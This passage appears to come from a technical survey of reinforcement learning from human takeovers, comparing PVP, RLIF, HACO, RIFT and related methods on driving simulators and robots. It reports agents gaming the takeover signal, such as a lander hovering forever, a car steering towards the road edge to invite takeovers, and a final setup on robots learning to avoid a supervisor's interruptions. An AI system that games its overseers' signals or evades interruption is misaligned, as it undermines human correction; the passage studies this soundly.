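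The learning algorithm is RLPD, a variant of soft actor-critic that makes many updates per step and uses several critics. It can start from a few recorded demonstrations. With the same kind of takeover signal, RLPD averaged 109 on the simulated hopper while another method, IQL, averaged 27, so the choice of algorithm matters.

### A three-step chain

Suppose a car passes through states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and reaches $s_3$, where the human takes over. A detour from $s_2$ avoids $s_3$ and never leads to a takeover or a human demonstration. The discount factor is 0.9. For simplicity, assume that PVP's labels hold exactly and that no value carries over from similar states.

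| Action | Value under PVP | Value under RLIF |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden action in $s_3$ | −1 | no data |
| Human's action in $s_3$ | +1 | 0 |
| Going from $s_2$ to $s_3$ | 0.9 | −1 |
| Taking the detour from $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Going from $s_1$ to $s_2$, if the car then goes to $s_3$ | 0.81 | −0.9 |

Under PVP the approach to the takeover becomes attractive. The update for $s_2$ uses the best action in $s_3$, which is now the human's, so the −1 on the overridden action never reaches the earlier states. In the TD3 version this takes some time. While the actor still prefers the overridden action in $s_3$, going there from $s_2$ is worth −0.9, and the sign changes once the actor has learned the correction. (The temporal-difference loss also acts on the human's action in $s_3$, which can shrink the positive values but doesn't change their sign.)

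Under RLIF, the approach from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has a negative value until the learner discovers the detour. The best value in $s_2$ is then 0, as is the value of going there from $s_1$, and only the turn towards $s_3$ is still penalised. If there were no detour, the approach would keep its value of −0.9, which would favour a different action in $s_1$. This is how RLIF can learn to slow down early from a driver who only ever brakes at the last moment.

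PVP's attraction to $s_3$ does little harm if the human's correction is good, because the car has learned how to get out of trouble there. The attraction also weakens when the human demonstrates ordinary driving, because the detour would also be worth 0.9 if it led to a state with its own +1 label. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely themselves, which would have created many such labels.

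### What each method assumes about the human

Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate the desired behaviour and stay attentive throughout training, and they note that PVP doesn't suit tasks that humans can't perform. They also don't model reaction time. At ten steps per second, a driver who reacts after half a second takes control five steps after the mistake. PVP then labels the action the agent proposed at the takeover, which may not be the one that caused the problem.

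They derive a bound on how often undesired actions occur during training. If $\kappa$ is the share of steps at which the human lets a bad action through, $\epsilon$ the error rate of the human's own actions and $\psi$ the share of steps under human control, the discounted number of undesired actions is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\psi = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.4. It applies to the human and the agent driving together, so it provides no guarantee once the human leaves.

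RLIF relies on the timing of the takeover instead. If a driver panics and swerves, PVP learns to copy a bad action, while RLIF records only that something went wrong beforehand. A driver who takes over out of boredom causes more trouble for RLIF, which then penalises behaviour that was fine. PVP still gets a usable demonstration, though it also lowers the value of whatever the agent proposed.

Luo and colleagues formalise this with a supervisor who acts according to one policy but judges actions using the value function of a reference policy, which may be better than the supervisor's own. Here the reference policy only determines when to intervene, and the learner receives no penalty for departing from it. The supervisor intervenes with high probability when the value of their own action exceeds that of the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$, and with low probability otherwise.

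Under this model, RLIF's shortfall from the best possible return is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the shortfall of the supervisor's policy or the reference policy, whichever is smaller. The second is $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ now measures how often the learned policy chooses a different action from these two policies. The bound for DAgger has the same second term, but its first term is always the supervisor's shortfall. Suppose the best return is 100, the reference policy achieves 90 and the supervisor achieves 82. If $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 5, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 10 + 5 = 15 and DAgger's is at most 18 + 5 = 23.

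The result assumes that the supervisor intervenes in the right places more often than not, that neither the supervisor's policy nor the reference policy would provoke avoidable interventions, and that the learner finds a policy that minimises interventions. A smaller worst-case bound on the shortfall also doesn't mean that RLIF does better in every task.

The theorem is less helpful than it looks for a poor demonstrator with excellent judgement. The proof places the learned policy's return within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the supervisor's return and the reference policy's, so the latter two returns can differ by at most twice that amount, or 10 in the example. If they differ by much more, either the assumptions fail or the second part of the bound is so large that the guarantee is weak.

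### PVP with real drivers in simulators

Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences as supervisors and used no simulated ones. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car had to reach a destination through heavy traffic and obstacles. The agents trained on 50 road layouts and then drove alone on 50 others. The table shows the results for people using a keyboard. IWR is a variant of cloning that gives more weight to takeover data. HACO is an earlier takeover method from the same research group. TD3 and SAC learned from a hand-written reward for a million steps, whereas PVP used 40,000 steps, or a little over an hour of driving.

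| Method | Steps under human control | Crashes during training | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | none | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Cloning | 30,000 | – | 2.17 | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| PVP without temporal-difference loss | 13,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22% |

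PVP needed the least human driving among the published methods and succeeded most often. Most of its success depended on the temporal-difference loss, which spreads the labels to other states. Without it, the success rate fell to 22 per cent. Supervision also prevented most of the crashes that ordinary reinforcement learning causes during training. But reaching the destination was evidently easier to teach than avoiding every collision. After training, the PVP agent crashed about twice as often per episode as the TD3 agent, and a human driver averaged only 0.39 crashes.

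In CARLA, another driving simulator, the agent received a bird's-eye image and trained for 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them controlled by people. PVP reached the destination in 73 per cent of test runs, compared with 60 per cent for IWR, 47 per cent for HG-DAgger and 40 per cent for HACO. TD3 never succeeded, even after a million steps. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered its success rate to 47 per cent, possibly because that reward didn't match what the drivers wanted.

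The game Grand Theft Auto V needed the least human input. PVP solved the driving task in 20,000 steps, which took 16 minutes, and people controlled 1,200 of those steps, or about 40 seconds of game time. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly. The test used a single new scene, so it is weak evidence of how well the driving would transfer to other roads.

How the agent drove also affected how well people could supervise it. When Peng and colleagues let PVP choose its actions with some randomness, its success rate in CARLA fell to 20 per cent and the human had to control almost twice as many steps. Participants said the car wobbled so much that they could not react in time when it suddenly left its lane. In a questionnaire, the five participants preferred standard PVP to the other takeover methods, but that is too few people to show how widely the preference holds.

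The numbers also warrant caution because the experimenters repeated most of the human-supervised comparisons only a few times or not at all, and because they reported the best checkpoint of each run, which a designer without a true score could not identify.

### PVP4Real on mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, add a behaviour-cloning term to PVP. The actor in their method, PVP4Real, minimises

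$$-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\left[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\right],$$

where the second average covers only takeovers. TD3+BC had to rescale the critic's values because they depend on the size of the rewards. Here the labels keep the values roughly between −1 and 1, and the objective uses no separate weight.

The first test of PVP4Real, in MetaDrive, used a simulated supervisor, a policy trained on 20 million steps that succeeded in about 80 per cent of episodes. The supervisor took over whenever it assigned a probability density below 0.05 to the agent's action. Over eight seeds, PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP. The reduction might be different with human supervisors, who get tired and may not apply the same rule at every step as the simulated one did.

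The tests on physical robots used real human supervision. A wheeled delivery robot learned to use colour and depth images to move along a corridor, and both it and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person from about four metres away. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. The baseline was a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

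| Robot and test | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, driving straight along the corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot, avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot, emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, following a person who suddenly stops | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot, following a person who turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

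The person never made a sharp turn during training. The cloned policy lost sight of the person and couldn't recover, because its recordings hardly ever included a lost target. In PVP4Real's training the robot made its own mistakes, so the human's corrections covered such situations. DAgger has the same advantage over plain cloning. Cloning was the only baseline on the robots, so the experiment can't show how much the proxy values contributed beyond this advantage.

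### HACO, HAIM-DRL and the cost of a takeover

HACO also raises the value of the human's action above that of the overridden one, but it minimises the difference $Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)$ without fixed targets. Expanding PVP's loss shows the connection:

$$(Q_h-1)^2 + (Q_n+1)^2 = 2(Q_n-Q_h) + Q_h^2 + Q_n^2 + 2.$$

The squared terms stop PVP's values from growing without limit. Peng and colleagues argue that this matters because people often push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, and an unbounded loss keeps reinforcing these extreme actions. In their MetaDrive tests, HACO succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes after training with a steering wheel, 14 per cent with a keyboard and none with a gamepad. PVP succeeded in 81 to 92 per cent across the three devices.

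Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, build on HACO and try to make the car considerate towards the traffic behind it. The actor maximises

$$\hat Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{EX}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{IM}}(s,a),$$

leaving out the weights. $\hat Q$ is the proxy value from takeovers and $\mathcal{H}$ rewards varied actions. $Q^{\text{EX}}$ estimates the future cost of takeovers, and $Q^{\text{IM}}$ the future disturbance to following cars.

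At the first step of each takeover, the agent receives a penalty of one minus the cosine similarity between its action and the human's. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an action, so if the agent brakes gently and the human brakes hard, without either steering, the penalty is 0. The disturbance penalty uses a standard model of human car-following to predict how the car's action will affect the speed of the vehicles behind it. This penalty is a preference that the designers wrote by hand, although Huang and colleagues describe the method as reward-free.

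One experienced driver supervised HAIM-DRL's training in MetaDrive with a steering wheel. A run of 30,000 steps took about 65 minutes, and the driver controlled 7,759 steps, or 26 per cent. Training involved an average of about 30 safety violations across three runs. The trained agent reached its destination in 85 per cent of test episodes, with 0.76 violations per episode. HACO did nearly as well, with 83 per cent success and 8,369 steps under human control. The two methods differed more in their rate of traffic disturbance, which after 20,000 steps was about 2 per cent with HAIM-DRL and 4 per cent with HACO.

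When Huang and colleagues removed the disturbance cost, success stayed at 85 per cent but disturbance rose, so the low disturbance had come largely from the hand-written cost and not from the takeovers. The cars behind the agent were simulated with the same kind of model that the cost uses, so human drivers might react differently. In CARLA, with 8,000 training steps, HAIM-DRL succeeded in only 38 per cent of test episodes, compared with 35 per cent for HACO.

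HACO's 83 per cent is far above the 36 per cent that the PVP experiments found for HACO with the same kind of input device in the same simulator. The drivers and possibly other settings differed. Comparisons between takeover methods across papers are unreliable when results for one algorithm vary this much.

Two further tests show that the method is sensitive to the takeover penalty. When every takeover carried a fixed penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point. When takeovers carried no penalty, it drove towards the edge of the road so that the human would take control. This resembles the three-step chain, where a state with a good human correction raises the value of the path leading to it. Both versions succeeded in 2 per cent of test episodes. The success rate also varied with the driver's style, from 40 per cent with a few long takeovers to 85 per cent with frequent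 short ones. Each of these versions was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### RLIF with simulated experts and a real operator

For most of their tests, Luo and colleagues used trained policies as supervisors, which let them vary the supervisor's skill separately from its judgement. The table compares RLIF with two imitation methods. A score of 100 represents expert performance on the walker and hopper, while the score on the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, is the success rate. With value-based timing, the supervisor usually intervened when the supervisor's action had a clearly higher value than the agent's under a reference value function.

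| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF far outperformed its weak supervisors, whereas the imitation methods outperformed theirs only on the pen and hopper, and by a much smaller margin. But RLIF also had better information. On the walker, the value function used to time its interventions came from a policy scoring about 110, even when the supervisor scored 20. In HG-DAgger and DAgger, interventions occurred when the agent's action differed too much from the weak supervisor's, so these methods did not benefit from the better value function. With the same weak supervisor, RLIF's score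 fell from 103 to 67 when the value function came from a policy scoring 60, and to 34 when it came from one scoring 10.

The demonstrations may account for some of the improvement. All methods began with demonstrations from expert policies, 50 runs each for the pen and hopper and ten for the walker. RLIF gave every transition in these demonstrations a reward of 0, the highest it can give, so the learner had good behaviour without penalties in its buffer before any takeover. This may help explain why RLIF scored 75 on the hopper with randomly timed takeovers by a supervisor that scored only 15. Cloning the demonstrations alone gave a score of 65.

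In the real-robot test, a human operator watched an arm with seven joints and took control by touching a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm had to use camera images to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In another, it had to unfold a cloth with a hook. Learning started from five imperfect demonstrations. The arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials after six rounds of interaction, which took 20 minutes, and unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. These tests show that the timing of a person's takeovers can provide enough information to learn short tasks in which failure is easy to see. Each episode lasted at most five seconds, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks in which a mistake becomes apparent only much later.

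### Applying a correction to predicted states

PVP and RLIF learn only from states that the car reached. A successful takeover prevents the car from reaching the dangerous states that would have followed, so there are no data about them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses predictions in place of the missing data.

At regular intervals, the algorithm predicts where the agent's current action would lead over the next $H$ steps and shows the human this path, so the human can take over before any danger arises. During a takeover, the algorithm also predicts the next $L$ steps as if the agent's rejected action had gone ahead. It records a preference for the human's action over the agent's in the current state and in every predicted state. With $L = 4$, a single human action produces five preferences.

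If a car is heading towards a parked lorry and the human steers left, the policy also learns to steer left in the positions the car would have reached closer to the lorry. This spreads the correction forward along the path the human prevented, whereas PVP's temporal-difference loss carries values back along the path the car took. The method needs an accurate prediction of the prevented path, and it assumes that the same correction remains right in the later states. Steering left may be right ten metres from the lorry, but at two metres only hard braking might help. A larger $L$ yields more training data from each takeover but makes it more likely that some of the preferences are wrong.

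## Why avoiding takeovers does not define the task

RLIF treats an agent that no longer provokes takeovers as one that has learned the task, but an agent can avoid takeovers without doing the task. For a simulated lunar lander, the developers of Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), a method explained below, wrote a supervisor program that stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF's penalty, −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

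These stops end the episode without the supervisor taking the controls, so the agent never receives a corrective action. Better optimisation would not have helped, because a lander that hovers forever and one that touches down gently both collect a total of 0, the highest the penalty allows.

### The set of policies that avoid takeovers

The geometry of occupancy measures shows how much the stops leave open. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be a policy's share of time in each state-action pair. Not every set of shares is possible, because the agent has to get to a state before it can spend time there. The shares must satisfy

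$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')$$

for every state, where $d_0(s)$ is the chance of starting in $s$ and $T$ gives the chance of moving there from another state. These equations are linear, and no share can be negative. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions.

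Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the human intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected takeover rate is

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

which is also linear in $\mu$. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge, a side or the whole shape. Training an agent to avoid takeovers confines it to this face, but doesn't determine where on the face it ends up.

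If at least one policy avoids takeovers completely, the face consists of the policies that never use a state-action pair with $\phi > 0$. This resembles the constraint behind the survival instinct, except that here no reward, not even a wrong one, ranks the remaining policies.

### How informative the stops are

Suppose the lander chooses only once, between hovering, descending slowly and descending fast. The possible occupancy measures then form a triangle with one of these choices at each corner. Let the true reward be 0 for hovering, 1 for a slow descent and −1 for a fast one, which ends in a crash.

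| What the supervisor stops | Policies that avoid stops | True reward on this face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole triangle | −1 to 1 |
| Fast descents | Edge from hovering to slow descent | 0 to 1 |
| Hovering | Edge from slow to fast descent | −1 to 1 |
| Hovering and fast descents | Slow descent only | 1 |

The smaller the spread of true reward across the face, the more informative the stops are. The size of the face is a less reliable guide. Stopping only fast descents and stopping only hovering both leave an edge, but stopping only hovering still permits the worst policy.

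If the human objects to every departure from the best action, and each state has one best action, the face shrinks to a single point and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task. If the human objects only to disasters, the face is large. RIFT's developers model the cases in between with a supervisor who intervenes when

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $Q^*$ is its value function and $B$ is the largest loss the supervisor will tolerate in a single step. Because this loss can recur at every step, an agent that never causes this supervisor to take over can still fall short of the best return by as much as $B/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $100B$.

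For example, suppose a landing is worth 200 from the lander's current position, and hovering for a step only postpones it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step of delay lowers the value from 200 to 198. A supervisor with $B = 3$ never objects to a loss of 2, so the lander can hover indefinitely and lose all 200. A supervisor with $B = 1$ intervenes as soon as the lander starts to hover.

A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is learning the task. In the lander experiments, both RLIF and RIFT learned to avoid stops, and only a separate landing test revealed the difference between them.

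### Choosing a point on the face with a prior policy

RIFT fills the gap with a prior policy $\pi_0$, an imperfect policy for the task that the designer already has, such as a clone of some demonstrations. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - w\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]\right)\right],$$

where $w$ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the prior. The earlier KL penalties kept an agent from exploiting errors in a reward. Here the penalty also has to supply the purpose of the task, since the stops only rule things out.

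Expanding the KL divergence shows how it does this:

$$-w\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[w\log\pi_0(a \mid s)\right] + w\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The penalty is equivalent to adding $w\log\pi_0(a \mid s)$ to the reward and giving the agent a bonus for varied actions. Soft actor-critic already includes such a bonus, so only the added reward is new. The method doesn't require knowledge of the reward, if any, that produced the prior $\pi_0$.

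Suppose that in some state two actions both avoid a takeover, now and later, and that the prior gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With $w = 1$, the added rewards are $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$. Alone, the added reward would make the agent always choose the first action, but the bonus for variety offsets this exactly enough to restore the prior's 80/20 split. RLIF's penalty is the same for both actions, so which one its agent chooses depends on chance variation in training.

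Now suppose instead that the second action leads straight to a takeover. The best policy multiplies its odds by $e^{-1/w}$.

| Weight $w$ | Chance of second action if neither leads to a takeover | Chance of second action if it leads to one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 20% | practically 0% |

Once $w$ is small enough for the agent to avoid takeovers, reducing it further makes no difference in theory, as long as it stays above zero. The agent stays on the face and follows the prior there. Setting $w$ to zero removes the preference, and in practice a very small weight can have the same effect. At $w = 0.001$, the added rewards of the two actions differ by only 0.0014, so an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimates would hide the difference.

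The experiments used continuous actions, which required a change to the prior. The usual soft actor-critic policy squashes its outputs to lie between −1 and 1. When RIFT's developers used the log-probabilities of such a policy as the added reward, the simulated running robot Half Cheetah got much worse even without any penalty for stops. They suspect that the squashing made extreme actions look too attractive. They replaced the prior with a normal distribution around its usual action, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the lander, with $w = 0.001$, the added reward then becomes, apart from a constant,

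$$-0.2\,\|a - a_0(s)\|^2,$$

where $a_0(s)$ is the prior's usual action. Moving one engine setting by 0.5 costs 0.05 per step, so doing it for 20 steps costs about as much as one stop.

This penalty uses the same squared distance as TD3+BC but is part of the reward, so the critic's value estimates can include penalties for future departures from the prior. The penalty also applies in unrecorded states, although Cohen and colleagues' warning about cloned reference policies applies there too.

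### When stops bring the agent closer to the expert

A prior that already did the task perfectly would need no stops, so what matters is whether the stops correct its mistakes. With the bonus for variety, any policy that gives every action some probability is the best policy for some reward. RIFT's developers use this to work out what reward would turn the prior into the expert's policy $\pi^*$. Apart from terms that don't affect the best policy, it is

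$$w\log\pi^*(a \mid s) - w\log\pi_0(a \mid s).$$

This is negative for actions that the prior takes more often than the expert would and positive for those it takes less often. Stops can supply only numbers between −1 and 0, so they can discourage actions the prior takes too often but can't directly encourage those it takes too rarely. They are most useful when the human steps in at actions that the agent tends to take and the expert doesn't.

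A second result gives a simpler condition. It measures the agent's distance from the expert as

$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_s \rho^*(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right],$$

where $\rho^*(s)$ is the share of time the expert spends in state $s$. Apart from a constant, this is the average behaviour-cloning loss on the expert's own actions. A sufficiently small penalty for stops reduces the distance if

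$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\left(\mu^{\pi}(s,a)-\mu^{*}(s,a)\right) > 0,$$

where $\mu^{\pi}$ and $\mu^{*}$ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert. The left-hand side is the agent's takeover rate minus the rate at which the same supervisor would stop the expert. If the supervisor's rule would stop the agent in 2 per cent of steps and the expert in 0.5 per cent, a small penalty helps. The supervisor doesn't need to see the agent's actions. If the stops depend only on the state, it is enough that the agent spends more time than the expert in the states that trigger them.

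The condition also identifies supervisors who don't help. Someone who presses the button at random stops both policies equally often, so the penalty brings no improvement on average. Someone who intervenes whenever the task is nearly complete stops the expert more often, so the penalty pushes the agent away from good behaviour. Because the result concerns only a small change to the reward, it doesn't guarantee that repeated training will reach the expert's policy, and RIFT's developers don't claim that it does.

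### Results on the lander, the cheetah and the walker

RIFT's developers tested it on the lunar lander, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker simulations. A policy trained on the true reward replaced the human supervisor. The priors were cloned from this policy's demonstrations and varied in skill. The developers compared RIFT with RLIF, which they treated as the same method with $w = 0$. They tested the trained agents without any stops.

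For the lander, the developers used tolerances of $B = 5$, 3 and 1, and counted an episode as a success if it scored at least 200. The prior in the main comparison succeeded about half the time. RIFT succeeded more often than RLIF at all three tolerances, and its advantage was largest when the stops were least informative. The developers chose the tolerances by checking how well RLIF did with them. RLIF's decline from one tolerance to the next is therefore partly a result of that choice, and RIFT's advantage at each tolerance is better evidence.

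The results were similar for the other two robots. With RLIF, Half Cheetah bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, whereas with RIFT it ran faster and more efficiently. Bouncing is another way of avoiding takeovers without doing the task well.

Further lander tests used a slow or unreliable supervisor. The table shows the share of successful episodes. A missed stop is one the supervisor should have made but didn't. A false stop interrupts acceptable behaviour. The false-stop rate is the chance of at least one false stop during an otherwise successful landing.

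| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or errors | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of due stops | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of due stops | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in 80% of good landings | 47% | 92% |
| False stop in 99% of good landings | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs. Most of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the figures in its column extend about 15 to 25 percentage points in each direction, so small differences between them mean little. But the collapse with a delay of 32 steps is much too large to be noise. A late stop penalises whatever the lander is doing by then, which may be harmless. In a simulator running at 50 steps per second, 32 steps would be about two-thirds of a second, a plausible reaction time for a distracted person.

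Missed stops do little harm to RIFT. If the supervisor misses a share $p$ of the stops it should make, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to $1-p$, but the set of takeover-free policies stays the same as long as $p$ is below 1. False stops do more harm because they end the episode before the agent sees what would have come next. At the highest rate of false stops in the table, RIFT had no clear advantage over RLIF.

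The remaining gaps are easier to see with supervisors that follow simple rules, like the one in the opening example. The developers plotted an expert's landings and programmed supervisors to stop the lander in regions the expert never entered, defined for example by vertical speed or horizontal movement. RLIF agents avoided the ground, and their behaviour varied greatly between training runs, as expected if nothing determines where on the face they end up. The prior guided RIFT agents to the landing area, but under the horizontal rules some of them crashed into the ground. Those rules did nothing to prevent crashes, and neither the prior nor the stops reliably taught the agents to slow down.

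The developers also tried vertical-speed rules that stopped some of the expert's own behaviour. RIFT agents still learned to land, but they approached more slowly than the expert or the prior, and some circled back for another attempt if the first failed. Neither the prior nor the expert demonstrations contained these behaviours, so a RIFT agent does more than copy its prior wherever the stops allow it.

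### The penalty weight and uninformative priors

RIFT's weight seems easier to set than the weight on a behaviour-cloning term. Weights spanning a factor of 10 to 100 gave near-optimal results, and the developers conclude that getting within a factor of 10 is probably enough. This fits the two-action example, where every sufficiently small weight produces the same policy. The best weight rose as the stops became less informative. The developers used 0.001 for the lander and 0.01 for the other two robots. However, they measured success with the true reward, which a designer in this situation doesn't have.

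Extreme weights failed as expected. At $w = 100$, the lander stayed close to its prior and didn't improve.

The quality of the prior matters less than whether it contains information about the task that the stops don't. To test this, the developers trained a prior from scratch using only the penalty for stops. It succeeded in about half of its episodes, much like the cloned prior in the main comparison, but using it in RIFT brought no meaningful gain over RLIF. This prior had learned only to avoid stops, so which of the many stop-avoiding policies it arrived at depended on chance rather than the task. The cloned prior also made mistakes, but it had learned from demonstrations of landing. With a randomly initialised prior, the usual penalty weight of 0.001 made the lander do worse than with no penalty.

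A designer can't tell whether a prior is useful from its success rate alone, and without a true reward may not even know that rate. The prior's source is a better guide. Human demonstrations of the whole task are likely to add information that stops leave out, but an older agent trained on the same stops is unlikely to.

### How the learner records a stop

A stop ends the episode, so it seems natural to mark the transition as terminal, which tells the critic that no further reward will follow. The critic's target is then just −1. RIFT instead treats the stop as an interruption of a task that could have continued, and uses

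$$y = -1 + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. This keeps the rules of the task the same with and without a supervisor, as RIFT's derivation requires.

Whether stops are marked as terminal has a large effect. In one lander test, the developers set the penalty for stops to zero, so the agent should have stayed with its prior. When they marked stops as terminal, it still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Ending an episode cuts off all later rewards, and the agent will depart far from its prior to prevent that. A similar tendency helped Li and colleagues' offline agents, but here a lander could get the longest episodes by never landing.

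### What corrective actions and task rewards could add

These experiments used a simulated supervisor instead of human subjects. It usually applied a fixed rule at every step and was not subject to fatigue. Training the lander took 2.5 million steps, with the actor frozen for the first 200,000 so that the critic could stabilise. At 50 steps per second, a person would have to watch for about 14 hours, compared with minutes for PVP4Real's robots. The results are good evidence for the argument about missing information, but they don't show that RIFT would be practical with human supervisors.

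This version of RLIF is also weaker than the one Luo and colleagues tested because its supervisors can't take the controls. RIFT's developers note that if the supervisor acts after intervening, a learner could store those actions as further examples of behaviour without a takeover. The lander could then learn that a gentle descent is safe. But because the descent would receive the same reward of 0 as hovering, the data still wouldn't make landing the better choice. PVP's labels would make landing better, at least in part, because they give the human's landing actions a value of +1. A behaviour-cloning term on the corrections would also favour landing over hovering.

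Another approach is to learn more from the steps at which the human does nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model how interventions occur and use this model to train the policy on steps with and without them. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough to learn a policy. How much a step without an intervention reveals depends on what the supervisor would object to. Their inaction during a descent is informative if they would have objected to hovering, but it reveals little about whether to land if they object only to crashes.

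A task reward can also be used to rank the policies that avoid takeovers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a backup policy takes over when the agent proposes an unsafe action, and the agent receives −1 as if the episode had ended. The penalty resembles RLIF's, but the agent also tries to earn a high return on its task, so hovering forever would normally be worse than landing. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) likewise gives the agent a reward signal alongside emergency stops. The stops keep the agent from spending time in unhelpful states, which greatly reduces the experience it needs but makes the final policy slightly worse.

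## How takeovers work alongside a task reward

When the designer has a task reward, takeovers no longer have to define the task. A lander that hovers forever misses the reward for landing, so the reward encourages it to land. But the human's actions now help earn that reward, and the learning algorithm can wrongly credit the agent for the human's success.

### Whether a rescued mistake earns credit

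Suppose a robot arm has to insert a peg. It receives a reward of 1 when the peg is in and 0 at every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The right movement would insert the peg at once, so its value is 1. Instead, the robot tilts the peg and would drop it if left alone, but a human takes over and inserts it on the next step.

A learner that adds up the rewards after the mistake values the mistake at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, almost as much as the right movement. TD3 and soft actor-critic instead use a one-step target, based on the value of the action that the agent itself would choose next. That action drops the peg, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.

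This works only if the critic's value estimate for dropping the peg is accurate. The table shows how the value of this mistake depends on the method and the critic.

| How the learner values the mistake | Value |
|---|---|
| Adding up rewards through the rescue | 0.9 |
| One-step target, critic values the robot's next action at 0 | 0 |
| One-step target, critic wrongly values it at 0.8 | 0.72 |
| One-step target, robot has learned the rescue | 0.9 |

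The value in the last row is correct, because a mistake that the robot can repair costs it only one step of delay. (If the human relied on something the robot can't sense, the robot may never learn the rescue.)

The overestimate in the third row is likely if the human always steps in. The buffer then contains the human's action when the peg is tilted but no example of the robot dropping it, so the critic has to extrapolate from the human's success. Long rescues make this worse, since a 50-step rescue adds 50 states in which the only recorded action is the human's. The critic needs some episodes in which the robot fails without help.

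Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, encountered this problem with robots that learn while they work. Human operators step in whenever necessary, so every recorded run ends in success, and they report that offline reinforcement learning struggled to learn values from such data. Their own method, Sirius, has no critic and instead clones the recorded actions, giving a high weight to the human's corrections and a low weight to the robot's actions just before a takeover. The low weight keeps the robot's mistake from getting credit for the run's success. The weighting relies on the assumption that the human stepped in because those actions were poor.

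Some learners use targets that sum several steps of reward before adding the critic's estimate. If a rescue falls within those steps, the target again credits the mistake with the human's success. Ending the sum at the takeover would avoid this.

### Interruptions and off-policy learning

The same difference between targets affects whether an agent learns to avoid its supervisor. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps by passing the supervisor or in three steps by taking a detour. The reward at the goal is 1, so the routes are worth 0.9 and 0.81. On the short route, the supervisor stops the robot half the time, and a stopped robot gets no reward.

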